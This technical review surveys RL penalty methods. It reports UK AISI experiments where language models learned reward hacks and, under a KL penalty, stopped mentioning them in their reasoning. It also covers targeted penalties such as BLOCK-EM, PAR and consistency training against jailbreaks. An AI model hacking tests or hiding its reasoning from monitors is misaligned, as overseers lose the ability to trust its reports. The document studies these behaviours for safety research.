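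The models learned to hack with or without the KL penalty, but with it their reasoning disclosed the hacking less often. Olmo-3-32b hacked openly without the penalty, but with it the model consistently hacked without mentioning it in its reasoning, across three seeds. In a single run of Qwen-2.5-32b, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it. UK AISI suspects that Qwen's earlier training on correct solutions to similar problems had taught it to write honest-looking reasoning regardless of what it did next.

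#### Why the penalty hides the hack

UK AISI explains the result with a framework that Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2026. It divides the reward into one part that depends only on the final output and another that depends only on the text of the chain of thought. The two conflict if reasoning text that scores well cannot describe the computation needed for a high-scoring output. A reward for passing hackable tests conflicts with a penalty for mentioning hacks, so the framework predicts that the model will learn to hide the hacking. A reward for reasoning in capital letters causes no such conflict, because the model can describe a hack in capitals. Kaufmann and colleagues' experiments on inserting backdoors into code and tracking coin flips agreed with the framework's predictions.

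UK AISI did not reward the reasoning text for its content, but a KL penalty acts like an extra reward of −β log(π/π_ref) on every token, including the reasoning tokens. The reference model rarely writes about cheating, so the penalty discourages the policy from writing about it.

This could favour hacking without announcing it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the reference model announces a hack in its reasoning once in 1,000 responses and then carries it out half the time, while after ordinary reasoning it hacks once in 200. A policy that always announces a hack and carries it out has a KL of ln 1,000 + ln 2 ≈ 7.6 nats. One that always hacks after ordinary reasoning has a KL of about ln 200 ≈ 5.3 nats. At β = 0.02 the two penalties differ by less than 0.05, but both policies pass the tests, so this is the only difference in their reward.

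UK AISI's measurements fit this account. The KL on reasoning tokens was much lower in the run where the model hid its hacks than in a run where the researchers had kept the reasoning faithful. The KL term made up only 2–3% of the total loss, so even a small penalty can have this effect.

The UK AISI researchers also considered other explanations. Habits from earlier training may account for some of Qwen's behaviour, but not for Olmo's, since Olmo reasoned openly without the penalty. The same result counts against the idea that the models had memorised three hacks and no longer needed to think about them. The models might also have worked out the hacks without writing down their reasoning. The researchers find this less likely, partly because they would expect such models to misbehave more widely than these did. They still describe their preferred explanation as a hypothesis.

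#### Two ways to reduce the effect

One remedy is to apply the KL penalty only to the final code, not the reasoning. With Olmo, this roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. (In one sentence of the post, the authors write that this run had KL only on the reasoning, but in their summary and the figure caption they write that it was only on the output.) By the arithmetic above, an answer-only penalty should favour open hacking, because the penalty is 0.7 nats for the open route and 5.3 for the silent one. Hidden reward on the reasoning tokens therefore can't fully explain the unfaithful reasoning.

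The other remedy keeps the full penalty but subtracts 0.5 from the reward when the judge finds the reasoning unfaithful. A successful hack earns 4, so a hidden one still earns 3.5, which leaves a strong incentive to hack. Even so, the model began to describe its hacks almost every time. The same judge decided the deductions and measured the result, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning what satisfies the judge. UK AISI is unsure whether training directly on faithfulness has other side effects.

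Models that hacked openly were about three times as likely to show misaligned behaviour in other tests. This held both without KL and with KL plus the faithfulness penalty, so the difference seems to be associated with open reasoning rather than the absence of KL. UK AISI suggests that a model that reasons explicitly about cheating may learn the lesson more deeply. If so, developers face a choice between a model that is easier to monitor and one that becomes less misaligned from learning the same hacks.

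The threefold figure comes from a few runs and could change considerably with more seeds. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* says the institute's earlier experiments produced reward hacking consistently, but misalignment inconsistently across models and runs.

#### Whether this happens in commercial training

UK AISI thinks the effect could occur in real training runs if the environments contain exploits and the model can use them without a chain of thought. To check the second condition, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini to find known exploits in several test environments without a chain of thought, and the models almost always succeeded.

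The researchers also give reasons for doubt. Their three hacks were easy and worked on every problem, but a harder one might force the model to reason about it openly. Commercial models may start out with more faithful reasoning. The institute's results were also less straightforward with the GPT-OSS models, which OpenAI had already post-trained. Those models learned to write two separate reasoning traces and described the hack in one of them.

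The largest uncertainty is whether leading developers use a KL penalty at all. UK AISI writes that most open training recipes include one or something equivalent, and names DeepSeek and Kimi, but Lambert lists recent Kimi models among those trained without a penalty against a reference model. Huang and colleagues' analysis may explain the disagreement. The Kimi method they studied has no explicit KL term, but it implicitly keeps the policy close to its most recent version. UK AISI tested a penalty against the frozen reference model, so its results do not show whether keeping the policy close to a moving reference would also suppress talk of hacking.

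Even so, UK AISI argues that a company that claims not to train on its models' reasoning should also report any KL penalty applied to that reasoning. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI accidentally let graders read the chains of thought in some of the RL for its recent models, and Anthropic has made the same mistake. A reviewer who asks only whether a grader saw the reasoning would miss a KL penalty, which also puts training pressure on that text but uses no grader.

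## Building a penalty on one behaviour

In UK AISI's experiments, a penalty on every change to the text discouraged models from writing about their hacks. A developer who wants models to keep doing so can penalise only a decline in that behaviour and leave the rest of the text free to change. The developer must choose a signal for the behaviour, the text to measure it on and the shape of the penalty. They must also decide whether to compare averages or single examples, where the penalty goes in the training code, and how much drift to allow.

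The running example for these choices uses 200 prompts, each containing a multiple-choice question and a hint, such as a note that an expert chose B. The reference model's chain of thought mentions using the hint on 160 of them (80%). RL rewards only correct answers, so the policy may keep using hints but stop mentioning them.

### Choosing the signal

The simplest signal is the probability of a fixed continuation. The developer appends a sentence such as "I used the expert's hint" to the reasoning and measures the probability that the policy and the reference model each assign to it. This needs no sampling and gives a value that varies smoothly, but it covers only one wording. A policy that switched to "the note settles it" would appear to have stopped acknowledging the hint.

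A classifier or a second language model can judge sampled responses instead, whatever their wording, but its mistakes affect the measured rate. Suppose it misses 10% of real admissions and wrongly detects one in 5% of the responses that contain none. If the true rate drops from 80% to 62%, the measured rate drops from 73% to about 58%, so an 18-point drop looks like 15 points. Comparing with the reference model removes most of the error, because both measurements contain it. A fixed target of 80% would leave the error in and penalise even the reference model for a 7-point shortfall. The comparison helps less if the classifier makes different mistakes on the two models, for example because RL changed the style of the reasoning.

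Comparing the policy's answers with and without the hint can show whether the hint had any effect. If the policy answers B 70% of the time with the hint and 25% without it, the hint accounts for 45 percentage points. This matters because a policy could keep its admission rate up by crediting hints it had ignored. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes RL that rewards models for disclosing what influenced them. In this setup, a frozen language model judges each response twice, once given only the final answer, to check whether it matches the outcome that the inserted text favours, and once to check whether the chain of thought discloses the influence.

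When the text doesn't reveal the behaviour, the penalty can use the model's internal activations instead. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on its hidden states, might estimate whether the hint influenced the answer. But RL changes the hidden states too, so a probe fitted to the reference model can stop detecting the behaviour.

A readout can also be accurate but give RL little to learn from. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on training a model to write training tasks, points out that a probe may classify held-out examples well yet give almost the same score to everything the current policy produces. Measuring how much the reward varies across the reference model's own samples can reveal this problem before training starts.

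### Choosing the text

Probabilities and activations depend on the text as well as the model, so the trained model and the frozen reference should process the same text. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) does this in supervised fine-tuning by also running a frozen copy of the model on each training example, so any difference comes from the weights.

To compare a rate such as hint admission, the developer instead gives both models the same prompts and has each write its own responses, because the behaviour lies in what each model writes. The reference model can do this once, before training, and the developer can store the result.

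The prompts should resemble the situations where the behaviour matters. If the same 200 prompts appear in every check, the policy can learn to admit hints only on those prompts. A larger pool makes this harder, and the developer should keep some prompts out of training for the final test.

### Choosing the shape

Write s for the signal and Δ = s(π) − s(π_ref) for the drift. If a fall in the signal is the unwanted direction, the three main shapes are

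$$\text{squared:}\quad \lambda\,\Delta^2$$

$$\text{one-sided:}\quad \lambda\,\max(0,\,-\Delta)^2$$

$$\text{corridor:}\quad \lambda\big[\max(0,\,\Delta-\tau)^2+\max(0,\,-\Delta-\tau)^2\big]$$

where τ is the tolerance, the amount of drift that costs nothing. A one-sided penalty can have a tolerance too, by dropping the first term of the corridor. The table gives the penalty at λ = 10, with a tolerance of 5.7 points for the last two shapes.

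| Policy's admission rate | Squared | One-sided | Corridor | One-sided with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 76% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

For the last column, the lower edge is 80 − 5.7 = 74.3%. At an admission rate of 62%, the shortfall is 0.123, its square is 0.015, and multiplying by λ gives a penalty of about 0.15. A chattier style adds no penalty under any of these shapes as long as the admission rate stays the same, whereas the full-distribution KL penalty for such a change was 25 nats in the earlier example.

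The squared penalty discourages a policy from becoming more open than the reference model, an effect few developers would want. A one-sided penalty, like the one in BLOCK-EM, avoids this. But a rise in apparent openness can also be a fault, for example if the policy starts to claim it used every hint it sees. A corridor limits changes in both directions. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a corridor around a trait score, again in supervised fine-tuning.

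A squared penalty has a very small slope just outside the tolerance and a larger one further away, while an absolute-value penalty has the same slope at every distance. A fixed penalty that applies once a score crosses a threshold is flat on both sides of the threshold, so it works only as part of a reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) covers this kind of fixed penalty and one proportional to the monitor's score. Both apply to the score itself, without subtracting a reference model's score.

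### Comparing averages or single examples

A penalty on the average lets opposite changes on different prompts cancel out. Suppose the policy stops admitting hints on 40 medical questions and starts admitting them on the 40 questions where the reference model never did. The rate is still 80% and the drift is zero, although the behaviour has changed on 80 of the 200 prompts.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EDIT*, ran into this problem when testing language models that grade exam answers. They edited the marking rules in six ways and divided the change in each model's marks by the correct change, so a ratio of 1 is ideal. Excluding responses that the model marked as zero, the ratios averaged 0.84 for the original model and 0.76 for a fine-tuned version, which makes the original look better. But the original overreacted to some edits and barely reacted to others. Its average distance from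 1 was 0.41, compared with 0.29 for the fine-tuned version. Wu and colleagues therefore used the average distance.

Comparing single examples prevents cancellation but adds sampling noise. If a model admits each hint with probability 0.8, two of its responses to the same prompt will differ in whether they admit the hint 32% of the time. A squared penalty on single responses would average 3.2 at λ = 10 even if RL had changed nothing.

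Small batches cause a milder version of the same problem. Because the penalty squares the deviation, random error in either direction increases it on average. For an admission rate p measured on n responses, noise alone adds λ × p(1 − p)/n to the expected penalty. With 16 responses and λ = 10, an unchanged policy receives an average penalty of about 0.10. Using a running average over recent batches reduces this.

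A workable compromise for rates is to split the prompts into groups and compare each group's average. With four groups of 50, the medical and legal questions can no longer offset each other, but two standard errors in each group are about 11 points instead of 5.7. Signals that are already probabilities or activations have no sampling noise on fixed text, so comparing them on every example is usually practical.

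### Putting the penalty in the loss or the reward

When the signal is a smooth function of the weights on fixed text, the penalty can be a term in the loss, and automatic differentiation computes its gradient. A judge's verdict on sampled text has no such gradient, so a penalty based on it has to be part of the reward.

The penalty in the example, 0.15 for the whole batch, has no effect on what the policy learns if a developer simply subtracts it from every rollout's reward. GRPO compares rollouts with others for the same prompt, so an equal deduction cancels out. More generally, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

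The correct reward follows from differentiating the penalty. Let a be the lower edge, and let s(y) be 1 if response y admits the hint and 0 otherwise, so that the admission rate p is the average of s(y). Below the edge,

$$\nabla\,\lambda(a-p)^2=-2\lambda(a-p)\,\nabla p=-2\lambda(a-p)\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[s(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

Giving every admitting rollout a bonus of 2λ(a − p) would produce this gradient. At an admission rate of 62% and λ = 10, the bonus is about 2.5. If a correct answer earns 1, an admission earns more than twice as much, even though the penalty is only 0.15. The size of a squared penalty is therefore a poor guide to the strength of its gradient.

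A penalty computed from activations can be a loss term or part of the reward. As a loss term, it directly changes the weights that produce the activations, so training can restore the measured value without changing what the model writes. In the reward, it affects the activations only by making responses with better readings more probable. This is less direct, but the policy's hidden states can still shift in ways that lower the penalty and leave the behaviour unchanged.

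### Setting the tolerance and the strength

The tolerance should be at least as large as the differences that chance produces. For a rate q measured on n independent responses, the standard error is √(q(1 − q)/n). With q = 0.8 and n = 200, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, so a tolerance of two standard errors is 5.7 points. Reducing that tolerance to 2 points would require 1,600 responses.

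That calculation includes the noise in only one of the two measurements. If the policy's rate comes from another 200 responses, two standard errors of the difference are 8.0 points, and the lower edge drops to 72%. But the formula overstates the noise when both models answer the same prompts and the reference model nearly always admits some hints and almost never admits others. The most direct check is to run the reference model several times with different random seeds and measure how much its rate varies.

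The rule for setting the penalty threshold depends on the kind of readout. The probe in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* scores each response separately, and its usual threshold flags 5% of the validation examples that should pass. Each flagged response incurs a fixed penalty equal to the correctness reward, which is 3.0 in the coding environment. If the validation data are representative, a policy that never does anything wrong still loses 0.15 per response on average in that environment. Wu and colleagues chose the tolerance that gave the largest difference between incorrect and correct responses in how often they were penalised. They based this choice on a random 10% of the training responses, without using any measure of final performance.

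The strength λ has to be large enough to resist whatever the reward pays for losing the behaviour. Suppose that hiding the hint earns g more than admitting it. Under the squared penalty, the policy settles where the bonus for admitting equals g, which gives a shortfall of

$$a-p=\frac{g}{2\lambda}$$

With g = 1 and λ = 10, the admission rate settles at 69.3%, 5 points below the edge. Keeping it within one point of the edge would take λ = 50. The developer rarely knows g in advance, so the usual method is to do several runs with different penalty strengths. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* lists penalties of half, one and two times the correctness reward.

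The training code can also adjust λ as it goes. It gives each admission a bonus of λ and, after each measurement, applies

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(a-p)\big)$$

where α sets the speed. The bonus grows while the rate is below the edge and shrinks while it is above. If the process is stable, it ends where the bonus just offsets the gain from hiding the hint, with no leftover shortfall. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β in a similar way to reach a chosen KL. The method needs an upper limit on λ, since λ would otherwise keep growing whenever the policy cannot meet the constraint.

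A very strong penalty can ruin task performance. *RLVP* (2026) reports that, in one sweep, agents trained on a penalty alone ended with zero task success on every seed. They had learned to avoid the penalty by doing nothing useful. *RLVP* recommends pairing each penalty with a credit for doing the right thing. The bonus for admitting hints already provides this credit. Wu and colleagues instead capped the penalty's weight at the largest value that could not push a correct response's score below an incorrect one's.

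### A value to stay near, a target, or an instrument

So far, the penalty has kept the policy near a value taken from the reference model. This suits a developer who is satisfied with the existing behaviour and wants to keep it unchanged during RL.

An absolute target suits a developer who wants the behaviour to improve, and it needs no reference model. With a target of 95% and a one-sided squared penalty at λ = 10, a policy that behaves exactly like the reference model is still penalised by 0.225. *Learning to Be Monitored* takes this approach. It rewards disclosure regardless of how often the original model disclosed, so RL keeps pushing the model to disclose more even if its disclosure rate hasn't fallen.

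A frozen copy can also be the instrument that takes the measurement, without supplying the value that counts as good. EDIT works this way. Its grader, based on Qwen3-8B, reads a question, a marking scheme and a student's answer, then reasons in steps towards a mark. After each step k, the training code adds the opening words of a final verdict and reads off the probability that the frozen copy gives to each possible mark. These probabilities give an expected mark, m̂_k. With T steps, a maximum mark M and the examiner's mark m*, the reward includes the term

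$$r_{\text{shape}}=-\frac{1}{M\,T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\max\big(0,\ |\hat m_k-m^*|-\tau\big)$$

Suppose the examiner gave 3 out of 4, the expected marks after three steps are 2.8, 1.5 and 2.9, and the tolerance is 0.75. Only the second expected mark is outside the tolerance, by 0.75, so the term is −0.75/12 ≈ −0.06. Wu and colleagues weighted it by 0.3 on their largest dataset, which brings it to about −0.02. By comparison, a final mark that is wrong by one point lowers the reward by 0.25. The penalty is zero within the tolerance and grows linearly outside it, and it is measured from the examiner's mark instead of the frozen copy's prediction.

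The frozen copy is the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint from which RL starts. Wu and colleagues freeze it mainly because a policy that supplied its own expected marks could lower the penalty by changing those marks instead of grading better. A fixed copy also keeps the reward from shifting during training and takes less compute to run. They chose this checkpoint because it was already a competent grader, so its expected marks were informative.

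This only makes sense if the copy's readings still describe what the policy believes. Wu and colleagues checked this by taking readings from both models at every step of 200 biology responses. The average KL between the two sets of mark probabilities was 0.026 for EDIT and 0.064 for plain GRPO from the same starting checkpoint. The gap also grew later in the reasoning for GRPO, but stayed flat for EDIT. Both runs also had an ordinary KL penalty with β = 0.02, so the difference comes from the extra reward term. These figures cover only beliefs about the mark, not how far the rest of the policy's behaviour moved.

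The term had a modest effect on grading. Over three seeds, it raised agreement with examiners on unseen biology questions by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The gain on a history dataset was 0.012, with a confidence interval that included zero. In a single run that started RL from the original Qwen model, without the supervised stage, the term did slightly worse than GRPO.

*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* also reads its probe from a frozen copy, which processes each task the policy writes. The score then depends only on the task, so changes in the policy's hidden states cannot affect it. However, a frozen copy receives only text. If the policy uses a hint and leaves no trace of it in the reasoning, a probe on the copy cannot detect this, but a probe on the policy's own activations might.

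### Internal signals compared with the pre-RL model

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an RL method that applies most of the procedure above to a single internal number, energy loss. A layer's energy loss is the sum of the absolute values in the hidden state entering it minus the same sum for the hidden state leaving it, averaged over the tokens of a response. In the models trained for the paper, final-layer energy loss rose throughout RL, and it rose most in responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacks, such as overcautious or repetitive ones.

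Their algorithm, EPPO, computes the energy loss ΔE of the supervised fine-tuned model on every training prompt and stores it. During RL, each response earns

$$\hat r(y\mid x)=r(y\mid x)-\eta\,\big|\Delta E_{\text{SFT}}(x)-\Delta E_{\text{policy}}(x)\big|$$

with η as the strength. The comparison is prompt by prompt, with the actual pre-RL model, and the penalty sits in the reward. Its shape is two-sided, but since energy loss only rose in practice, Miao and colleagues treat it as a penalty on increases. The stored values date from before RL, so each model's number comes from its own response and differences in the text contribute to the drift.

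Energy loss has no value in itself and is useful only as long as it tracks reward hacking. Miao and colleagues prove that the upper bound on a response's relevance to its prompt falls as energy loss rises, but only up to a threshold. Beyond it, the bound rises again, and they leave open what happens to relevance itself.

Another approach makes the comparison inside the reward model. *InfoRM* (2024) trained a reward model to squeeze each response into a compact internal code that keeps what matters for human preference and discards the rest. It used the space of these codes to detect over-optimisation. The extended version, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, turned the detector into a penalty called IBL. The developer first collects responses from the supervised fine-tuned model and computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of their codes. A new response with code h then loses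 γ times its Mahalanobis distance, where γ is the strength:

$$\mathrm{IBL}=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

In one dimension, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the reference responses have a standard deviation of 2, a response 6 units from their mean has a distance of 3. Dividing by the reference model's spread makes a given shift count for more in directions where that model varies little. Euclidean distance and cosine distance did not separate the hacked responses clearly, and neither did the codes of an ordinary reward model.

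IBL compares each response with the whole population of reference responses rather than with the reference model's answer to the same prompt, so a response that would be typical for a different question may receive only a small penalty. IBL also penalises any distance from the mean, however small. In a space with many dimensions, even the reference model's own responses lie some way from the mean, so a policy can lower its penalty by writing responses that are closer to the mean than the reference model's usually are.

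The same work includes a distance cut-off that could serve as a tolerance, but uses it only for monitoring. If the reference codes are normally distributed, their squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, so the developer can flag any response at a distance that fewer than 1% of reference responses would reach. The share of flagged responses stayed low early in RL and then jumped as hacking began. Penalising only the distance beyond that cut-off would turn IBL into a one-sided penalty with a tolerance.

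Largely the same team developed EPPO and IBL. They compared each with a KL penalty, using GPT-4 to choose the better response. The table gives the percentage of wins, ties and losses for the targeted method. In the IBL comparisons, both IBL and the KL penalty used the InfoRM reward model.

| Method and model | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPPO, Llama3-8B | 59 / 30 / 11 | 46 / 33 / 21 | 51 / 29 / 20 |
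| EPPO, Mistral-7B | 38 / 36 / 26 | 36 / 30 / 34 | 41 / 38 / 21 |
| IBL, Llama2-7B | 57 / 30 / 13 | 30 / 46 / 24 | 41 / 41 / 19 |
| IBL, Mistral-7B | 51 / 33 / 16 | 33 / 40 / 27 | 45 / 38 / 18 |

The targeted penalties won more often than they lost in every case, but on harmlessness prompts three of the four margins were only 2 to 6 points. Because these are judgements of overall quality, they support the claim that a narrower penalty leaves RL more room to improve responses, but give only indirect evidence about whether any particular behaviour, such as refusing, stayed the same.

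### Rewards centred on reference responses

The reference model can also supply a baseline for the policy to beat. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, score the supervised fine-tuned model's response to each prompt with the reward model and then train on

$$r_{\text{RL}}=\mathrm{sigmoid}(r-r_{\text{ref}})$$

Under PAR, a response that scores the same as the reference response gets a reward of 0.5. One that scores 2 higher gets 0.88, and one that scores 5 higher gets 0.993, so raising the score further adds almost no reward. PAR averages over ten reference responses per prompt by default, but one was enough for good results.

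With Gemma2-2B, ordinary PPO led to such severe reward hacking that the trained model's responses beat the reference model's only 0.1% of the time after correcting for length. With PAR, this win rate was 70.8%. Rescaling rewards by their running minimum and maximum gave 67.0% without using reference responses, so much of the benefit seems to come from limiting the reward. But centring helped among the sigmoid-like functions Fu and colleagues compared. On Qwen3-4B-Base, where ordinary PPO showed no clear collapse, PAR made little difference.

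PAR uses the pre-RL model on every prompt, but its reward doesn't penalise the policy for differing from that model. A policy could stop refusing altogether and still earn a reward of nearly 1 if the reward model scored its responses highly. The PAR runs kept a small KL penalty on the full distribution, with a coefficient of 0.005, and this was the only term that held the policy near its old behaviour.

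### Consistency training

Consistency training looks even more like a reference penalty, because it trains a model to match a frozen copy of itself, although the copy sees a different prompt. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) pair a clean prompt with a wrapped version that adds a jailbreak (text meant to get round the model's refusals) or a user's wrong opinion. They then use supervised fine-tuning, not RL, to train the model to treat the wrapped prompt like the clean one.

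They tried two signals. Bias-augmented Consistency Training (BCT) has the starting model answer the clean prompt and trains the model to give that answer to the wrapped one. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) compares hidden states h instead, at layer l and token position t:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(\text{wrapped})-h_{\text{init},t,l}(\text{clean})\big\|^2\Big]$$

The second term is computed with the starting weights and stays fixed. Matching every token position caused erratic behaviour, so ACT matches only the final stretch of text that the two prompts share. The best λ was about 0.0001 for ACT and 1 for BCT, so a value tuned for one signal is a poor guide to the right value for another.

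On Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT cut the success rate of jailbreaks on one test set from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over two test sets, jailbreaks succeeded 5.7% of the time after BCT and 38.1% after ACT. But the BCT model answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, while the ACT model answered 88.3%. Training with both methods gave almost the same result as BCT alone.

During BCT on a smaller Gemma model, the hidden states for clean and wrapped prompts grew further apart even as the outputs became more alike. During ACT, the hidden states stayed close but the token loss barely fell. A developer who holds either an activation or the output near its reference value can't assume that the other will follow.

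Consistency training extends a model's existing good behaviour to new prompts, so the starting model has to behave well on the clean prompts. For the jailbreak data, Irpan and colleagues kept only pairs where the model refused the clean request but complied with the same request wrapped in a jailbreak, because otherwise training could have made the model consistently unsafe. Their frozen copies were the starting weights of Gemma and Gemini models. The method doesn't require these weights to predate RL.

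In the hint example, consistency training would teach the model to answer as if the hint were absent, so it would have no use of the hint to admit. To turn the ACT loss into a penalty on drift, a developer would run the frozen copy on the same prompt as the policy, including the jailbreak. The penalty would then preserve the copy's behaviour on that prompt, even if the copy complied with the jailbreak.

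## Two targeted penalties in detail

Two published methods cover every step from choosing a signal to measuring the penalty's effect. Researchers have tested both only in supervised fine-tuning, not in RL. BLOCK-EM restrains 20 internal features that can cause emergent misalignment. The trait-score corridor limits changes in the probability a model assigns to a few fixed answers. Both use the chat model from before fine-tuning as the frozen reference.

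### Features from a sparse autoencoder

At every layer, a language model represents each token as a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers. A single number in that list rarely corresponds to anything a person could name, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and reuses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite a hidden state h as a sum of features, with only a few active at a time:

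$$h\approx b+\sum_k z_k\,d_k$$

Here d_k is the direction of feature k in hidden-state space, z_k ≥ 0 is its activation, and b is a constant. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used an existing SAE for the 20th of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The SAE has about 131,000 features, and they kept it fixed throughout.

### How BLOCK-EM selects its 20 features

The selection needs a model that is already misaligned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned Llama on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice, after which it also behaved badly on unrelated prompts. They then ran the misaligned model and the original on 44 prompts unrelated to finance, such as jailbreaks and questions that invite deception.

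They calculated how much each feature's average activation changed from the original model to the misaligned one, then kept the 250 features with the largest rises and the 250 with the largest falls. These changes are only correlational, since fine-tuning can change features that have no effect on behaviour.

They therefore tested the 500 candidates by steering, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden state of every token while the model runs, without changing the weights. They steered the original model in the direction the feature had shifted and measured how much misalignment rose. They also steered the misaligned model in the opposite direction and measured how much misalignment fell. The feature's score is the rise plus the fall. For example, a feature that raises misaligned answers from 0% to 10% in the original model and lowers them from 40% to 26% in the misaligned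 one scores 24 points. The 40 highest-scoring features that had risen and the 40 highest-scoring that had fallen went on to the last stage.

With one response per prompt, steering 500 features in two models takes 44,000 responses. Steering all 131,000 features would take more than 11 million, so the comparison of activations, which takes little compute, comes first.

Comparing features at the same steering strength is not quite fair, because some make the output incoherent at lower strengths than others. In the last stage, Ustaomeroglu and Qu therefore tried a range of strengths for each remaining feature. They scored each feature at the highest strength that left no more than 10% of responses incoherent, and kept the best 20. For the set in their main experiments, they required an effect in both models but ranked the features only by how much steering them repaired the misaligned model.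 They found little difference between this rule and the combined score.

### The loss and its frozen copy

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then started again from the original Llama and fine-tuned it on the same financial advice, this time with a penalty. Let K⁺ be the selected features that rose in the misaligned model and K⁻ those that fell. The penalty is

$$L_{\text{block}}=\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max\big(0,\,z_{t,k}-z_{t,k}^{\text{ref}}\big)^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\max\big(0,\,z_{t,k}^{\text{ref}}-z_{t,k}\big)^2\Big]$$

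and the full loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss plus λ times this term. Here z is the activation in the model being trained and z^ref the activation in the frozen copy, at token t of training example x. Both models read the same example, and the average covers only the tokens of the answer.

A feature in K⁺ can fall without penalty, but any rise adds to the loss. At λ = 1,000, a rise of 0.01 in one feature on every answer token adds 0.1 to the loss, and a rise of 0.1 adds 10.

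The features come from jailbreaks and similar prompts, but the penalty measures them on financial advice. BLOCK-EM can therefore work only if the change that causes harm elsewhere already shows up in these features when the model processes its training data.

### What BLOCK-EM achieved in one pass through the data

This is a demanding test, because the model has to learn to give bad financial advice without becoming harmful in general. Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured general misalignment on 29 prompts they had not used to select the features. Two other language models graded each response for severity from 1 to 5, and a response counted as misaligned if it scored 4 or 5.

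Without the penalty, misalignment rose from 0% to 40%. At λ = 1,000 it rose to 21%, with hardly any incoherent output. At λ = 100,000 it rose to only 2.8%, but 12% of the output was incoherent. The model kept giving bad financial advice over a wide range of penalty strengths.

Some of the incoherence may come from layers 21 to 32. The penalty's gradient reaches only layers 1 to 20, so the layers above adapt to the task loss alone. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed close to its level without the penalty, even at λ = 50,000.

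They also reused the 20 finance features while fine-tuning on six other kinds of bad data, including health advice, legal advice and code with security holes. At λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by an average of 93%. Incoherent output rose by 2.72 percentage points, and task adherence (how often the model gave the bad answers it was trained to give) fell by 4.14% in relative terms. A developer could therefore find the features once and reuse them to reduce misalignment from other datasets, at least when all the data consist of bad advice or bad code.

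A larger set of 42 features did better, but the reported figures are inconsistent. For the same penalty strength, one passage gives a 97% reduction in misalignment and a 40% rise in task adherence, while a caption gives 95% and 25%. One version of the abstract also has "up to 95%", while the version on BLOCK-EM's page for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has "up to 97%". The result for 20 features is safer to quote.

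#### Comparison with KL

The KL baseline came from Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried KL coefficients from 0.01 to 1 on the same six kinds of data. For a similar reduction in misalignment, the KL penalty usually lowered task adherence more and raised the training loss more than BLOCK-EM did.

This is expected when the task itself requires a large change in output. A model that used to give sound advice has to make unsound advice probable, and a KL penalty on those answers directly opposes that change. BLOCK-EM opposes the change only to the extent that it involves the 20 features. However, BLOCK-EM requires an example of the failure to find its features, while KL requires only the original model.

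#### Controls

Penalising 20 random features did not reduce misalignment. Penalising the 20 features that shifted most, chosen without steering tests, reduced it only partly. The benefit therefore depends on which features the penalty covers, and the steering tests improve the choice.

The penalty's strength also depends on the direction assigned to each feature. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept the same 20 features but shuffled which ones belonged to K⁺ and K⁻, the penalty became much weaker. It was also weaker when they used only the rising features or only the falling ones.

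They also varied the number of features from 1 to 20, and misalignment dropped sharply at about 13. The three features added between 10 and 13 had little effect alone, so the drop seems to come from covering enough features rather than from adding a crucial one. The full method also reduced misalignment in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each with its own SAE and selected features.

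### How misalignment came back

All of these results come from one pass through 5,900 examples in batches of 64, or about 92 updates. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. After two passes at λ = 3,000, misalignment was about 32%.

The model became misaligned even though the 20 features had not moved in the forbidden direction. The penalty term stayed close to zero the whole time, so a developer watching only that term would have concluded that the method was still working.

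Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations:

1. The features changed their meaning, so that holding their activations in place no longer held the behaviour in place.
2. The misalignment moved to other directions in layer 20 that the 20 features did not cover.
3. The layers above 20 learned to produce misaligned answers from a hidden state that still looked normal.

The third explanation is the easiest to test. They froze layers 21 to 32 and again trained for longer. Misalignment still returned, so it does not require changes in the upper layers.

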